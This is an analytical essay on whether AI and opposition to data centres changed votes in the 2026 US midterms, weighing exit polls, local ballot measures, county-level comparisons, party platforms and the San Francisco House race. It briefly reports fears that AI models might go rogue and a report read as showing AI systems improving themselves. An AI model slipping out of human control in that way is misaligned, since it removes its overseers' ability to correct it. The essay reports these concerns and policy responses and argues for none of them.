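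CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) concludes that opposition to data centres benefited Democratic candidates, because most people who opposed one locally voted Democratic. That evidence alone doesn't support the conclusion, because most opponents could have voted Democratic even if the issue changed no votes. Lundry reports that in the same exit poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans were opposed. If an electorate of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans all voted for their own party regardless of data centres, about 43 of the Democrats and 31 of the Republicans would be opponents, so 58% of opponents would have voted Democratic.

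The same problem applies to Ohio, where CBS News (2026) reported that people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown. A better test would be whether Republicans who disliked data centres deserted their party more often than Republicans who didn't. CBS found that most Republicans disliked them, but that Republicans still "predominantly voted for Republican candidates". A few may have deserted, and in a close race that could be enough to change the result.

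Opposition to data centres had grown, though the polls used different questions and samples. A September 2025 poll cited by Fortune found that 44% of Americans would welcome a data centre nearby. By May 2026, Gallup found seven in ten opposed to one in their own community, according to Newsweek, and the exit poll in November found 76% opposed.

### Two polls by interested parties

The lowest figure from after the election comes from a poll by Brent Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, in which 1% of respondents said AI drove their vote. Mills quotes Buchanan calling AI "literally the bottom option", so respondents must have chosen from a list, and the figure is best compared with the 3% in the NBC and TrueDot polls. Mills doesn't give the question's wording or the sample size. If respondents could pick only one reason for their vote, even an issue that half of them cared about could come last.

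Cygnal works for Republicans, many of whom had reason to play the issue down, but the firm hadn't always played it down itself. In August, Cygnal's *What Is a Populist?* (2026), based on 1,500 likely voters, named data centres as one of the forces shaping the midterm electorate, alongside turnout, populism, distrust and economic frustration. The two findings are compatible, because data centres could have added to people's distrust and their frustration about money, and those voters would then have told a pollster in November that money drove their vote.

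Climate Power, an advocacy group that wants technology companies to build clean energy for their data centres, commissioned an exit poll from Hart Research in battleground districts. Voters there preferred the Democrats to the Republicans on AI data centres by 21 points, whereas neither party had an advantage in August, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). They agreed by 56% to 20% that Trump and the Republicans had put data centres ahead of the American people. They also blamed data centres more than oil and gas companies or Trump for worsening energy prices.

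An advocacy group chose which of these results to release and wrote the memo describing them, in which it also urged the new Democratic majority to adopt its principles. The numbers may still be accurate. The change since August is the most interesting result because it suggests that Democrats became the more trusted party on AI, an issue on which Boudreau found in September that many people trusted neither party.

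But an advantage on an issue measures which party people prefer, and in November 2026 they preferred the Democrats on nearly every issue. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that immigration was the exception in the NBC results. Someone who had decided to vote Democratic because of the war or food prices would probably have said that the Democrats were better on data centres too. To show that the issue won votes, Hart Research would have needed to find people who preferred the Democrats on data centres before they supported the party.

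### Reasons people find afterwards

These post-election polls all depend on voters knowing why they voted as they did. There is good evidence that voters often don't know and give plausible reasons anyway.

In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz analyzed surveys in which the same people were interviewed several times. One of his cases was George W. Bush's proposal, in the 2000 presidential campaign, to let workers invest part of their Social Security pension contributions in the stock market. During the campaign, people's views on the proposal increasingly matched their choice of candidate. Lenz found that most of this match came from people who had already picked a candidate, learned that candidate's position and adopted it, rather than from people choosing a candidate because of the issue.

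*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013) describes an experiment that Hall, Strandberg and colleagues ran during Sweden's 2010 general election campaign. They asked people to fill in a questionnaire on the issues that divided the left from the right, then secretly changed some of the answers to favour the other side. When they handed the questionnaires back and asked for explanations, people noticed no more than 22% of the altered answers. Many defended opinions they had not expressed a few minutes earlier.

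In 2026 Democratic candidates across the country were telling their voters that data centres were raising electricity bills. A loyal Democrat who had never considered the matter in 2024 could have been persuaded and sincerely told an exit pollster that it was a major factor in their vote. The effect may have run the other way among Republicans, since those who disliked their local data centre but stayed with the party had a reason to say it hadn't mattered much.

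TrueDot's wording experiment suggests how much polls may overstate data centres as a reason for people's votes. The share of voters crediting data centres was 57% with the first wording and 33% with the second. With about 976 people in each half of the sample, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than four or five points. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, though it still depends on how well people know their own motives. The exit poll's 56% seems more comparable to the result from TrueDot's first wording than its second.

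People's explanations for disliking data centres may be no more reliable. They usually mention electricity bills first, and in a University of Houston poll 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise theirs. The Salata Institute, a climate research centre at Harvard, used statistical analysis to see which expectations went with opposition, instead of asking people for their reasons. Those who expected higher electricity prices tended to oppose data centres, but they also tended to expect pollution and a worse place to live. Accounting for these other expectations shrank the link with electricity prices by about half. Expected quality of life in the community was nearly three times as important as anything else the researchers measured. People may cite electricity because it is a respectable reason that candidates have already given them, when they have a broader feeling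 about what a data centre would do to their town.

### One hundred voters and one result

The high and low numbers can describe the same people. The table shows how 100 imaginary voters would answer each pollster's question, based on the real percentages. The questions are paraphrased.

| Question | Answers out of 100 | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| Would you oppose a data centre in your community? | 76 say yes | SSRS |
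| Were AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in your vote? | 56 say yes | SSRS |
| Did candidates' positions on data centres influence your vote at all? | 33 say yes | TrueDot |
| Which of these 15 issues mattered most in your vote? | 3 pick data centres | TrueDot |
| Which of these drove your vote? | 1 picks AI | Cygnal |
| What is the country's most important problem? | 0 or 1 name technology | Gallup |

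Ruth, the invented pharmacy technician, would be one of the 76. She might well be one of the 56 too, because she minds about the data centre and a pollster has just asked her about it. But she answers the open question with grocery prices, and she voted Republican as usual. Most of the 56 could be voters like her, or Democrats who dislike data centres and would have voted Democratic anyway.

None of the six questions measures how many people would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue, and AI's effect on the result depends only on that number. Suppose the Democrat wins 52 to 48 among these hundred voters, one of whom picked AI as what drove her vote.

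Suppose a Democrat beats a Republican by 52 votes to 48, and one of the Democrat's voters gives AI as her reason. If she has voted Democratic all her life, the result would have been the same without the issue. If she would otherwise have voted Republican, the result would have been 51 to 49. Her switch widened the margin from two points to four, because it added a vote to one side and removed one from the other. If she would otherwise have stayed at home, the Democrat would have led by 51 to 48, so AI added about one point to the margin.

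In general, with every term a percentage of the electorate:

change in margin ≈ 2 × (switchers to the Democrat − switchers to the Republican) + (extra Democratic voters − extra Republican voters)

"Extra" voters are those who turned out because of the issue, minus those who stayed at home because of it. A Democrat who calls for a ban on data centres might gain two homeowners and lose a construction worker, and all three would have given the same answer to the exit poll.

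Buchanan's 1% isn't an upper limit on the effect either. Two of the other voters might have named the cost of living as their main reason but been so evenly torn between the candidates that data centres decided their votes. Without the issue, the race would have been tied at 50 to 50, so AI would have changed the margin by four points even though neither voter is counted in the 1%.

In Ohio, Brown beat Jon Husted by about five points, so data centres would have had to bring him a net 2.5% of voters to account for his whole lead. The following estimates assume that Ohio voters answered as the country did, though they may well have cared more, given the number of local fights there. If all of the 3% who put data centres first had switched from the Republicans, the issue was worth six points and decided the seat. If only one in five of them had switched, it was worth 1.2 points and Brown would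 have won without it. Among the 33% who said that candidates' positions had influenced them, about one in thirteen switching would have been enough. That share is plausible, but so is one in fifty, which would have been too few.

To choose between those figures, a pollster would have to follow the same voters through the campaign, as in the surveys Lenz used, and record whom they supported before data centres became an issue. An exit poll can't provide that earlier record, however many people it reaches.

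### Data centres and the danger of AI

Nearly all of this evidence concerns data centres. Lundry gives the exit poll item as "AI and data centers" in NBC's report and as "AI data centers" in the AP's. With either wording, voters who feared losing human control over AI would have given the same answer as voters kept awake by a data centre's cooling fans, so the 56% doesn't measure how many people voted out of fear of advanced AI.

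Surveys that ask about the technology itself find unease. In October 2026, 64% of Americans told the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, that AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A month earlier, the centre had found that 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% the year before. Democrats accounted for much of that increase (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*). Neither question asked people to connect their opinions with a vote. Many of those who are uneasy also use AI, and most people in Boudreau's survey said they used it at least once a day.

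In polls that allow a comparison, worry about the danger of AI ranks below worry about its economic effects, as it did behind electricity bills in TrueDot's survey. But TrueDot asked about data centers, which may not be what people with the strongest fears about AI are afraid of. Gallup's open question let people name AI for any reason, and in most months fewer than six people in 1,200 named technology of any kind. Cygnal's post-election survey listed AI as an option, and 1% of voters chose it, some perhaps because of power bills or jobs rather than the risk from advanced systems.

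## Votes on data centres in 2025 and 2026

Unlike polls, election results record what people did, but people choose a candidate for many reasons. Candidates hostile to data centres won in very different places in 2025 and 2026, and most of them were Democrats in two years when Democrats were winning nearly everywhere. Crediting the issue with a victory requires evidence that the candidate did better than another Democrat would have done in the same seat.

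### Three states in November 2025

Georgia elects the five members of its Public Service Commission, which decides what the state's main electricity company, Georgia Power, may charge. On 4 November 2025 the Democrats Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard each beat a sitting Republican commissioner by about 25 points. Donald Trump had carried the state by two points a year earlier, and no Democrat had won a statewide election for state office there since 2006. Georgia Power's bills had gone up six times since the start of 2023, partly to pay for a nuclear plant that opened years late. The company wanted to build more power stations, mainly to supply data centres, and the Democrats warned households that they would pay for the new stations too.

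A commissioner's main job is to set the price of electricity, so voters had little else to judge the candidates on. That makes Georgia the best evidence from 2025 that electricity bills can change votes. Compared with the 2024 presidential result, the margin moved 27 points towards the Democrats, about three times the shift in the governors' races in Virginia and New Jersey on the same day. However, fewer than a third as many Georgians voted as in 2024. Atlanta and other Democratic cities were electing mayors, while much of rural Georgia had nothing else on the ballot. Some of the extra shift must have come from who voted, and some of the anger was about the nuclear plant.

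Virginia has more data centres than any other state, and the largest cluster is in Loudoun County, outside Washington. John McAuliff, a Democrat who had advised the Biden White House on climate policy, campaigned mainly on data centres in a state legislative district that covers parts of Loudoun and neighbouring Fauquier County. He beat the Republican incumbent, Geary Higgins, by about two points. The margin was so narrow that either local opposition to data centres or the national mood could have decided the seat. Democrats went from 51 to 64 of the chamber's 100 seats in the same elections, and Abigail Spanberger won the governorship by 15 points. If McAuliff only matched Spanberger in his district's precincts, he probably owed his seat to the wider swing to the Democrats.

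In New Jersey both candidates for governor campaigned on electricity prices, which had risen by nearly a fifth that summer. Mikie Sherrill promised a freeze. Jack Ciattarelli responded by blaming the outgoing Democratic governor's clean energy policies and promising to take the state out of a regional scheme that makes power stations pay for their carbon emissions. The regional grid's independent monitor attributed much of the rise in prices to demand from data centres, but voters could be angry about their bills without knowing or accepting this. Sherrill won by about 14 points.

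Kamala Harris had carried both states by about six points in 2024, so Virginia moved nine points toward the Democrats and New Jersey eight. If data centres had strongly affected the vote, Virginia should have moved much further than New Jersey, which has far fewer of them. The comparison gives no sign of a large statewide effect, but it is crude, because Virginia had also lost thousands of federal jobs under Trump and New Jersey's Democrats were defending eight years in office.

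### Forty-one local contests

On 3 November 2026, some towns voted on data centres directly. The election encyclopedia Ballotpedia counted 41 local contests that day, and the side opposing development won 40 of them (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*).

| Result | Type of measure | Contests | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Complete ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
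| Passed | Partial ban, such as a ban on large sites | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Passed | Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Passed | New zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Passed | Voter approval for big projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Passed | Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio |
| Passed | Advisory vote against development | 2 | Illinois |
| Failed | Advisory vote for development | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
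| Failed | Rezoning or other approval for development | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
| Failed | Review requirement for developments | 1 | North Dakota |

The exception was Harwood, a small town near Fargo, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres. A developer had already started building a $3 billion AI data centre there in 2025.

Forty of the 41 contests went the same way, but voting was less widespread than that total suggests. Ohio held 21 of the contests and Illinois seven, together about two-thirds of the total. Four of Ohio's concerned separate pieces of land in one town, Wilmington. Nine of the 41 were advisory.

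Opponents also influenced where the votes took place, since a town where few people object to a data centre is unlikely to hold a vote on one. In Wilmington, the council had rezoned land for a $6 billion data centre, and a residents' group petitioned to overturn the decision. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records that the group filed 1,529 signatures in March and needed 1,122. The Wilmington contests therefore count among the 13 failed proposals favourable to data centres, even though opponents forced the vote. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, so their referendums never reached the ballot.

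Two earlier measures in 2026 passed by wide margins. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, the site of a large campus planned for OpenAI, required the city to get their approval before creating a special tax district costing more than $10 million. The measure passed by 2,710 votes to 1,371, or 66% to 34%, in a county that Trump carried in 2024. In June, Monterey Park, a strongly Democratic suburb of Los Angeles, banned data centres permanently with more than 86% of the vote, according to Inside Towers' *Monterey Park, CA Voters Back Permanent Data Center Ban*. That margin somewhat overstates the strength of data centre opponents. Governing reports that the measure had no formal opposition and that the developer had withdrawn in March, saying it would stay out of the campaign.

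Republican areas also voted against data centres. Adams County, Ohio, where about four in five voters chose Trump in 2024, adopted zoning rules in two unincorporated areas, where developers can now build only on land with the right classification. Wilmington is the seat of a county where Trump won about three-quarters of the vote. At the webinar Mills covered, Nathaniel Persily said that Democrats and Republicans differed little, "at least in their votes", in the areas that passed moratoria and other restrictions.

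This cross-party agreement does not easily explain the Democratic victories. A Republican in Adams County could vote to keep data centres out and still vote for every Republican candidate on the same ballot. A direct vote even removes one reason to vote against her party, since it lets her address the problem herself.

Across Ohio, many people who wanted a ban on new data centres did not vote for Sherrod Brown, who campaigned against data centres in the Senate race. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports an October 2026 Bowling Green State University poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban. Brown won by five points, so he received little more than 52% of the vote. If the poll describes the people who voted, at least 18% of them wanted a ban and did not vote for him. The real share must be higher, because some of Brown's voters would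 not have wanted a ban.

### Governors and senators

The Democrats who took governorships from Republicans in Nevada and Iowa, like those in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, had hard-line stances on data centres in their platforms, according to *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Greg Abbott after demanding a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could meet to pass restrictions. Abbott had called the state "the epicenter of AI development" in 2025 and accepted more than $9 million from donors connected to data centres, according to Gault's *American Voters Overwhelmingly Reject AI Data Centers* (2026). The state had more than 300 working data centres and plans to double the number. Hinojosa's pause could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of planned projects, roughly the output of 88 large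 nuclear reactors, depending on how she carries it out, according to an estimate in Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026).

Other Texas Democrats also took up the subject. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) notes that James Talarico, the new senator, wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected as the state's agriculture commissioner since 1986, told the Associated Press that his promise to fight data centres had been critical, and that ranchers everywhere he went were afraid for their water.

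Tucker may be right, but few voters could name an agriculture commissioner, let alone his policies, and a party that wins such an office after 40 years has usually benefited from a wider swing in its favour. Ruddock found data centres in Democratic platforms all the way down the Texas ballot, so there are few Democrats in the state who didn't raise the issue to compare Tucker with.

Stan reports that in South Carolina the Democrat Annie Andrews beat the Republican senator Darline Graham, nicknamed "Data Center Darline", despite $4.8 million from super PACs linked to Leading the Future. No other Democrat in the table below started as far behind.

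| State | What Democrats took from Republicans in 2026 | Trump's margin in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | Senate seat | 18 points |
| Texas | Governorship and Senate seat | 14 points |
| Iowa | Governorship and Senate seat | 13 points |
| Ohio | Governorship and Senate seat | 11 points |
| Nevada | Governorship | 3 points |
| Georgia | Governorship | 2 points |

Georgia's new governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, needed only a small shift in the vote, so a good Democratic year is enough to explain her victory without data centres. The same is true of Nevada. South Carolina and Texas are better places to look for an additional effect, because ordinary midterm swings rarely overturn leads as large as those in the two states.

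But according to Aronoff, the 2026 midterms were the Democrats' biggest congressional landslide in half a century. By Bonatesta's count, two days after the vote Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats and Republicans had not gained seats in any chamber. The chambers that changed hands included both houses in New Hampshire, which is not a major site of data centre construction. The other causes of the Democratic win that Garofalo lists applied in every state, including those with little conflict over data centres.

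Candidates' positions on data centres are of limited help in explaining who won, because so many winners held the same one. ABC News cites a count by Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, which covered 34 governors' races with a declared winner. In 32 of them the winner supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 winners supported a ban or moratorium. If many losing candidates held the same view, it can't explain the results. In Wisconsin the Republican candidate pressed his Democratic opponent, David Crowley, to take a harder line. Crowley then came out for a moratorium and won, but a voter who disliked data centres could have chosen either man.

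A fairer test would compare Democrats who campaigned on data centres with Democrats who didn't. Heatmap News cites a study in which the Tech Oversight Project, a group run by former Democratic staff, found advertising about holding technology companies to account in 74% of the House seats that Democrats most wanted to flip. The remaining quarter or so could serve as a comparison group. If Democrats gained, say, an average of 12 points in seats with the advertising and 10 in seats without it, the advertising might explain the two-point difference, or none of it, because campaigns run a message where voters already like it.

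Heatmap News argues that data centres "probably didn't actually flip many votes" in the 2026 midterms, though it accepts that Democrats often attacked them and that the election went very badly for the industry. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by four University of Massachusetts survey researchers for Talking Points Memo, suggests instead that Republicans lost support because of their ties to an unpopular industry. In the researchers' August survey of 1,000 adults, 52% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community. The party therefore had voters to lose over the issue, but a survey taken before the election can't show that it lost them.

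### Counties with data centres and counties without

Comparing places can do more, since a national swing reaches a county whether or not it has a data centre. What matters is the difference between two changes:

extra shift = (change in the Democratic margin where there is a data centre) − (change where there isn't)

If the Republican lead falls from 40 points to 28 in the first group of counties and from 40 to 30 in the second, Democrats gain ground in both, but the first group shifts only two points more. Subtracting the second group's shift from the first's removes the effects of the war, food prices, the president's unpopularity and anything else that affected both groups equally.

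Within a week of the midterms, Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns on AI safety, compared voting shifts in counties with and without large data centres. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) describes the group's memo, which covers 1,540 counties in 16 states. Counties with large data centres moved 2.2 percentage points further towards the Democrats than other counties in the same state, and this pattern appeared in 14 of the 16 states. If data centres made no difference and each state independently had an even chance of showing the pattern, it would appear in at least 14 states about once in 480 tries.

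Luck is a poor explanation, but a hidden difference between the two groups of counties is a good one. Developers look for power lines, fibre-optic cable, cheap land and often a nearby city, which leads them to growing counties on the edge of metropolitan areas. Even without data centres, such counties might have moved further towards the Democrats in 14 of 16 states in 2026.

Humans First tried to deal with this by looking at narrower groups of counties. Among counties that Trump had won by at least 20 points, those with large data centres moved 2.1 points further than those with no project, before any adjustment for other differences. For strongly Republican counties where a project had only been proposed, Humans First adjusted for past votes, recent voting trends, population, race and how rural the county was, and found a gap of 1.1 points. This is the most persuasive number in the memo,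 because the gap remains after the adjustments and a proposal can't yet have brought in new residents who might vote differently. However, the adjustments that Fox News lists don't include income or education, and education has become one of the best predictors of how white Americans vote.

According to the memo, the Republican vote in strongly Republican counties with large data centres fell by 1.1% more than in comparable counties, while the Democratic vote didn't change significantly. This suggests that some Republicans stayed at home rather than switching sides, which fits Bronner's estimate that most of the Democrats' gain in Senate races came from changes in who voted. But in a county that would have split 65 to 35, losing 1.1% of the Republican votes narrows the margin by only half a point, far short of the 2.1-point shift. Either the two figures come from different comparisons, or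 something other than Republicans staying at home produced most of the shift.

The memo describes its findings as an association, not proof that data centres changed votes. It was written by people who campaign on AI and would like Republicans to fear the issue, so the caution counts in their favour.

The Economist matched polling data with the locations of data centres. In its results, published in October 2026 and quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Data Centers*, people living within two kilometres of a site were about six percentage points more likely to support the Democrats than people further away. Six months earlier there had been no difference.

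That last detail makes the finding harder to dismiss. If people near data centres leaned Democratic simply because they were younger or more urban, they should have done so in the spring as well. Instead, their preferences shifted over six months, and shifted more than other people's. Data centres may not have been the cause, since suburbs of every kind may have been moving the same way. A national poll also reaches few people who live that close to one. Still, this is the only one of these comparisons that shows the gap opening during the campaign.

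A six-point difference in the Democratic share within two kilometres of a data centre would have little effect on a county's overall vote. If 5% of the county's voters live that close, it adds 0.3 points to the Democratic share, or about 0.6 to the margin. If both analyses are right, people who live much too far away to hear a data centre must have been reacting too.

These estimates are large enough to decide a close race. McAuliff's margin in Virginia was about two points, roughly the size of the gap that Humans First found a year later. They are too small to decide most of the famous ones. Suppose that 60% of Ohio's voters live in counties with large data centres, and that the buildings caused the entire 2.2-point shift. The effect across the state would be about 1.3 points, and Brown won by about five. (If the figure refers to the Democrats' share of the vote and not to the margin, the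 effect doubles to 2.6, which is still not enough.)

Control of Congress is harder to attribute to data centres. Aronoff put the Democrats on 259 House seats, so the issue would have to have decided 42 of them to account for the majority. In the Senate, where the Republican vice-president breaks ties, four of the Democrats' 54 seats would have been enough. Those four could be Ohio, Texas, Iowa and South Carolina, but the issue would have had to decide all of them.

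A comparison of counties can't reveal an effect that is the same everywhere, and neither can Grossmann's finding of a nearly uniform swing. AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, counted more than $380 million in television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one. Voters 50 miles from the nearest site also saw those advertisements and paid electricity bills. If these persuaded some of them to vote Democratic, the Democratic vote rose in counties without a data centre and the measured gap shrank. County results can support a modest local effect, but they can't establish the size of any national effect.

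### AI, or land and bills

The ballot measures are about land, electricity, water and money. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on developments that exceed 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day, so a large enough factory would also need one. The Port Washington measure applies to any expensive tax district, and one in Janesville, Wisconsin, applies to the cost of a project on a single site. Talking Points Memo includes a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage among the year's data centre measures. No measure on Ballotpedia's list restricts what an AI system may do or requires anyone to test it.

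The wording of the measures is weak evidence of why people supported them, because a town council has power over land and hardly any over software. Someone worried about superhuman AI might have voted for the zoning measure in Adams County because it was the only relevant one on the ballot. The reasons people gave are therefore more useful than the legal text. In Monterey Park, residents talked about noise, air pollution and electricity rates, according to Governing. When the Massachusetts researchers asked opponents to explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life. In El Paso, the organiser Matthew Rodriguez told Ruddock that rural Texans had noticed that the same people who were closing their schools for lack of money were "giving billions to data centers". His complaint would also apply to data centres that had nothing to do with AI.

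Some evidence suggests that AI itself increased opposition to data centres. Loudoun County has had data centres since the 1990s, and for most of that time they were an unremarkable source of tax revenue. The recent ones are much bigger and use much more power, which may be enough to explain the change. But the gap that The Economist found appeared within six months, and the noise from a working data centre changes little between April and October. New construction and rising bills could explain part of the gap, as could a campaign that taught people to associate nearby data centres with an industry they had come to distrust.

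Distrust of an industry is still very different from fear of losing control over what it builds. Hinojosa's moratorium, Talarico's tax plan and Tucker's promise to the ranchers would appeal equally to a voter who thought AI was harmless or didn't work.

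## AI in American party platforms and candidates' programmes

Written programmes are a better guide than advertisements to whether candidates ran on AI risk, because in a programme candidates have room to explain the danger and the law that would deal with it. A candidate can attack data centres in a thirty-second advertisement without having any view on AI. But few voters read programmes, and advertisements show more clearly what candidates thought would win votes.

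### Will Hurd's plan of 2023

Will Hurd, a former CIA officer and Republican congressman from Texas, entered the presidential race in June 2023 while still on the board of OpenAI. Valley News (2023) reported that he spent an hour discussing AI at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire that July and largely avoided abortion and guns. In September he became the first candidate in the Republican primary to publish an AI plan, according to Axios' *First AI plan in Republican primary* (2023).

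Hurd opened his campaign's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* by warning that AI threatened 85 million jobs worldwide, and went on to describe a technological "Cold War with China". He also wanted developers to obtain a permit for powerful AI models, as a company must for "a nuclear power plant or a parking lot", and would have given them no special protection from lawsuits. The permit proposal was strict even by the standards of 2026, because it would have allowed the government to refuse a permit, whereas state laws such as New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure.

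Hurd withdrew on 9 October, less than three weeks after releasing the plan. Hurd (2023), in *Statement by Will Hurd on the Campaign's Next Steps*, put his support in New Hampshire polls at 3% and said he had narrowly failed to qualify for the second debate. His withdrawal is weak evidence of voters' views on AI permits, because he had also called Trump "lawless" and "selfish" while running in a party that was about to nominate Trump again. Hurd also left AI off his list of the country's biggest problems, which Ballotpedia's *Will Hurd presidential campaign, 2024* gives as inflation, illegal immigration, crime and homelessness.

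### The two platforms of 2024

Trump took up AI as an issue through his opposition to President Biden. In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. At a rally in Iowa that December, Trump promised to cancel the order and to ban the use of AI "to censor the speech of American citizens", according to The Washington Times (2024).

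The following July the Republican Party (2024) wrote the pledge into its platform. The party called Biden's order "dangerous", accused it of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas", and said it would support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The 37-word paragraph comes between paragraphs on cryptocurrency and space, and does not mention jobs, children, data centres or the danger of advanced AI. AI is also absent from the twenty headline promises that open the platform.

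Trump kept the promise, although AI was not among his party's top twenty. He rescinded Biden's order on the day he took office and signed his own three days later, Fortune (2025) reported.

The Democrats wrote more about AI than the Republicans did, but their platform was also much longer overall, at over 41,000 words compared with about 5,000, according to Gradient Flow's *AI and Technology in the 2024 DNC Platform*. They wrote that AI had "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril", promised workers a say in how employers use it, and took credit for Biden's request that a federal agency set standards for testing powerful models before release. Center for AI Policy's *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024) praised the rhetoric for covering all the main themes of AI safety. However, Tech Policy Press (2024) judged that AI was not a major priority in the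 document. The Democrats finished writing the platform before Biden withdrew from the race, so it is a better record of his administration than of what Kamala Harris wanted to campaign on.

GZERO Media's *What do Democrats want for AI?* noted that Harris and her party said little about AI at their convention. Her acceptance speech had one line on it, a promise to make sure that "America, not China, wins the competition for the 21st century", quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024). She made the same point in her debate with Trump that September, naming AI and quantum computing as races the country had to win. In the Republican primary debates a year earlier, Chris Christie had insulted Vivek Ramaswamy by saying he sounded like ChatGPT.

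Fortune (2024) suggested that the 2024 presidential election might be the first in which the candidates offered competing visions for AI, but noted that AI wasn't yet a top concern for voters. The visions did differ, and a voter who wanted the government to see safety tests had a reason to prefer Harris, though it was set out in a 92-page document that the voter would have had to search.

### Three supporters of regulation in San Francisco

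Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, had done more about AI risk than almost anyone else who ran for Congress in 2026. According to Mission Local (2026), he took up the issue in 2023 after meeting San Franciscans who feared that AI models might soon carry out cyberattacks, help people make biological weapons or go rogue. His first bill, SB 1047, would have required safety testing and made developers liable for harm their systems caused. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, but a year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

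Scott Wiener, "the AI-safety world's congressional pick" according to the title of Pho (2026), ran for the House seat of Nancy Pelosi, the retiring former Speaker. His two main rivals, Saikat Chakrabarti and Connie Chan, were also Democrats who wanted to regulate AI. Chakrabarti was a wealthy former technology worker from the party's left, and Chan sat on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors.

| | Wiener | Chakrabarti | Chan |
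|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | Minimum safety standards with independent checks; courts able to halt development | A federal licence before a company trains a top model | Doubted that AI would prove as powerful as many hope and fear |
| Jobs | Larger unemployment benefits; a tax on companies that profit from AI | A federal job guarantee and a 32-hour week | Rules to prevent mass job losses |
| Data centre moratorium | Against | For | For |
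| Result | Won | Lost in the primary | Lost in November |

Wiener differed from Chakrabarti and Chan in his emphasis on AI risk. Chakrabarti proposed a strong remedy for it, similar to Hurd's permit, but his campaign's *Plan for Artificial Intelligence* lists catastrophe fourth of six points, after publicly owned AI, new jobs and a fairer share of the gains. Chan put jobs first and raised the possibility that the whole industry was a bubble.

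Chakrabarti made the sharpest attack on Wiener, accusing him of watering down SB 53 after meeting industry lobbyists and of getting "a huge super PAC" as his reward, New India Abroad reported. The Anthropic-backed non-profit Public First Action spent more than $3 million supporting Wiener, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). Wiener replied that the group backed him because he had acted on the issue before any other American lawmaker.

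In California the two leading primary candidates advance to the November election whatever their party, and in this race they were Wiener and Chan. *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes* (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026) reported that Chan conceded the day after the election, when Wiener led the count by 55.5% to 44.5%. Because party labels did not separate the candidates, a single issue could have mattered more than usual. But KQED's *San Francisco Is Ground Zero for AI* (2026) found that both wanted AI regulated and disagreed about how. They differed plainly on the moratorium, which Wiener opposed. His win may be very little evidence of what voters thought of it, since hardly anyone would build a large data centre in so crowded a city. Voters also had plenty of other reasons for their choice, including Wiener's well-known housing laws and Pelosi's endorsement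 of Chan.

The race provides some evidence that AI risk can come up when campaigns canvass voters. Canvassers had been fielding general questions about AI for months. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI*, reports that both campaigns began preparing them for harder questions after 8 September, when an Anthropic researcher's public outburst spread alarm about companies "gambling with our lives". Much of the industry works in San Francisco, however, so the same conversations were not necessarily happening in states such as Ohio.

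Wiener made his boldest proposals after he won. In December he called for a block, at least until strong safeguards exist, on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He also called for a limit on the computing power companies may use for research and training, and wanted Congress to act within a hundred days. "We are running out of time," he told an audience in San Francisco (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). His campaign's *Tech Policy* promised "common sense guardrails" but included neither the block nor the limit.

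A report published by the evaluation group METR shortly after the election may explain the change. Many people read it as evidence that self-improvement had begun at Anthropic, and Wiener called it "very concerning". He may also have thought a partial halt to AI research was a poor campaign issue, and he won the seat without promising any halt in writing.

### Republicans and state AI laws

Federal preemption of state AI laws divided Republicans more than Democrats. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the Republican effort to remove it, arguing that states had to be free to protect children and musicians until Congress did so. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, had organised a letter against the ban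 from 17 Republican governors.

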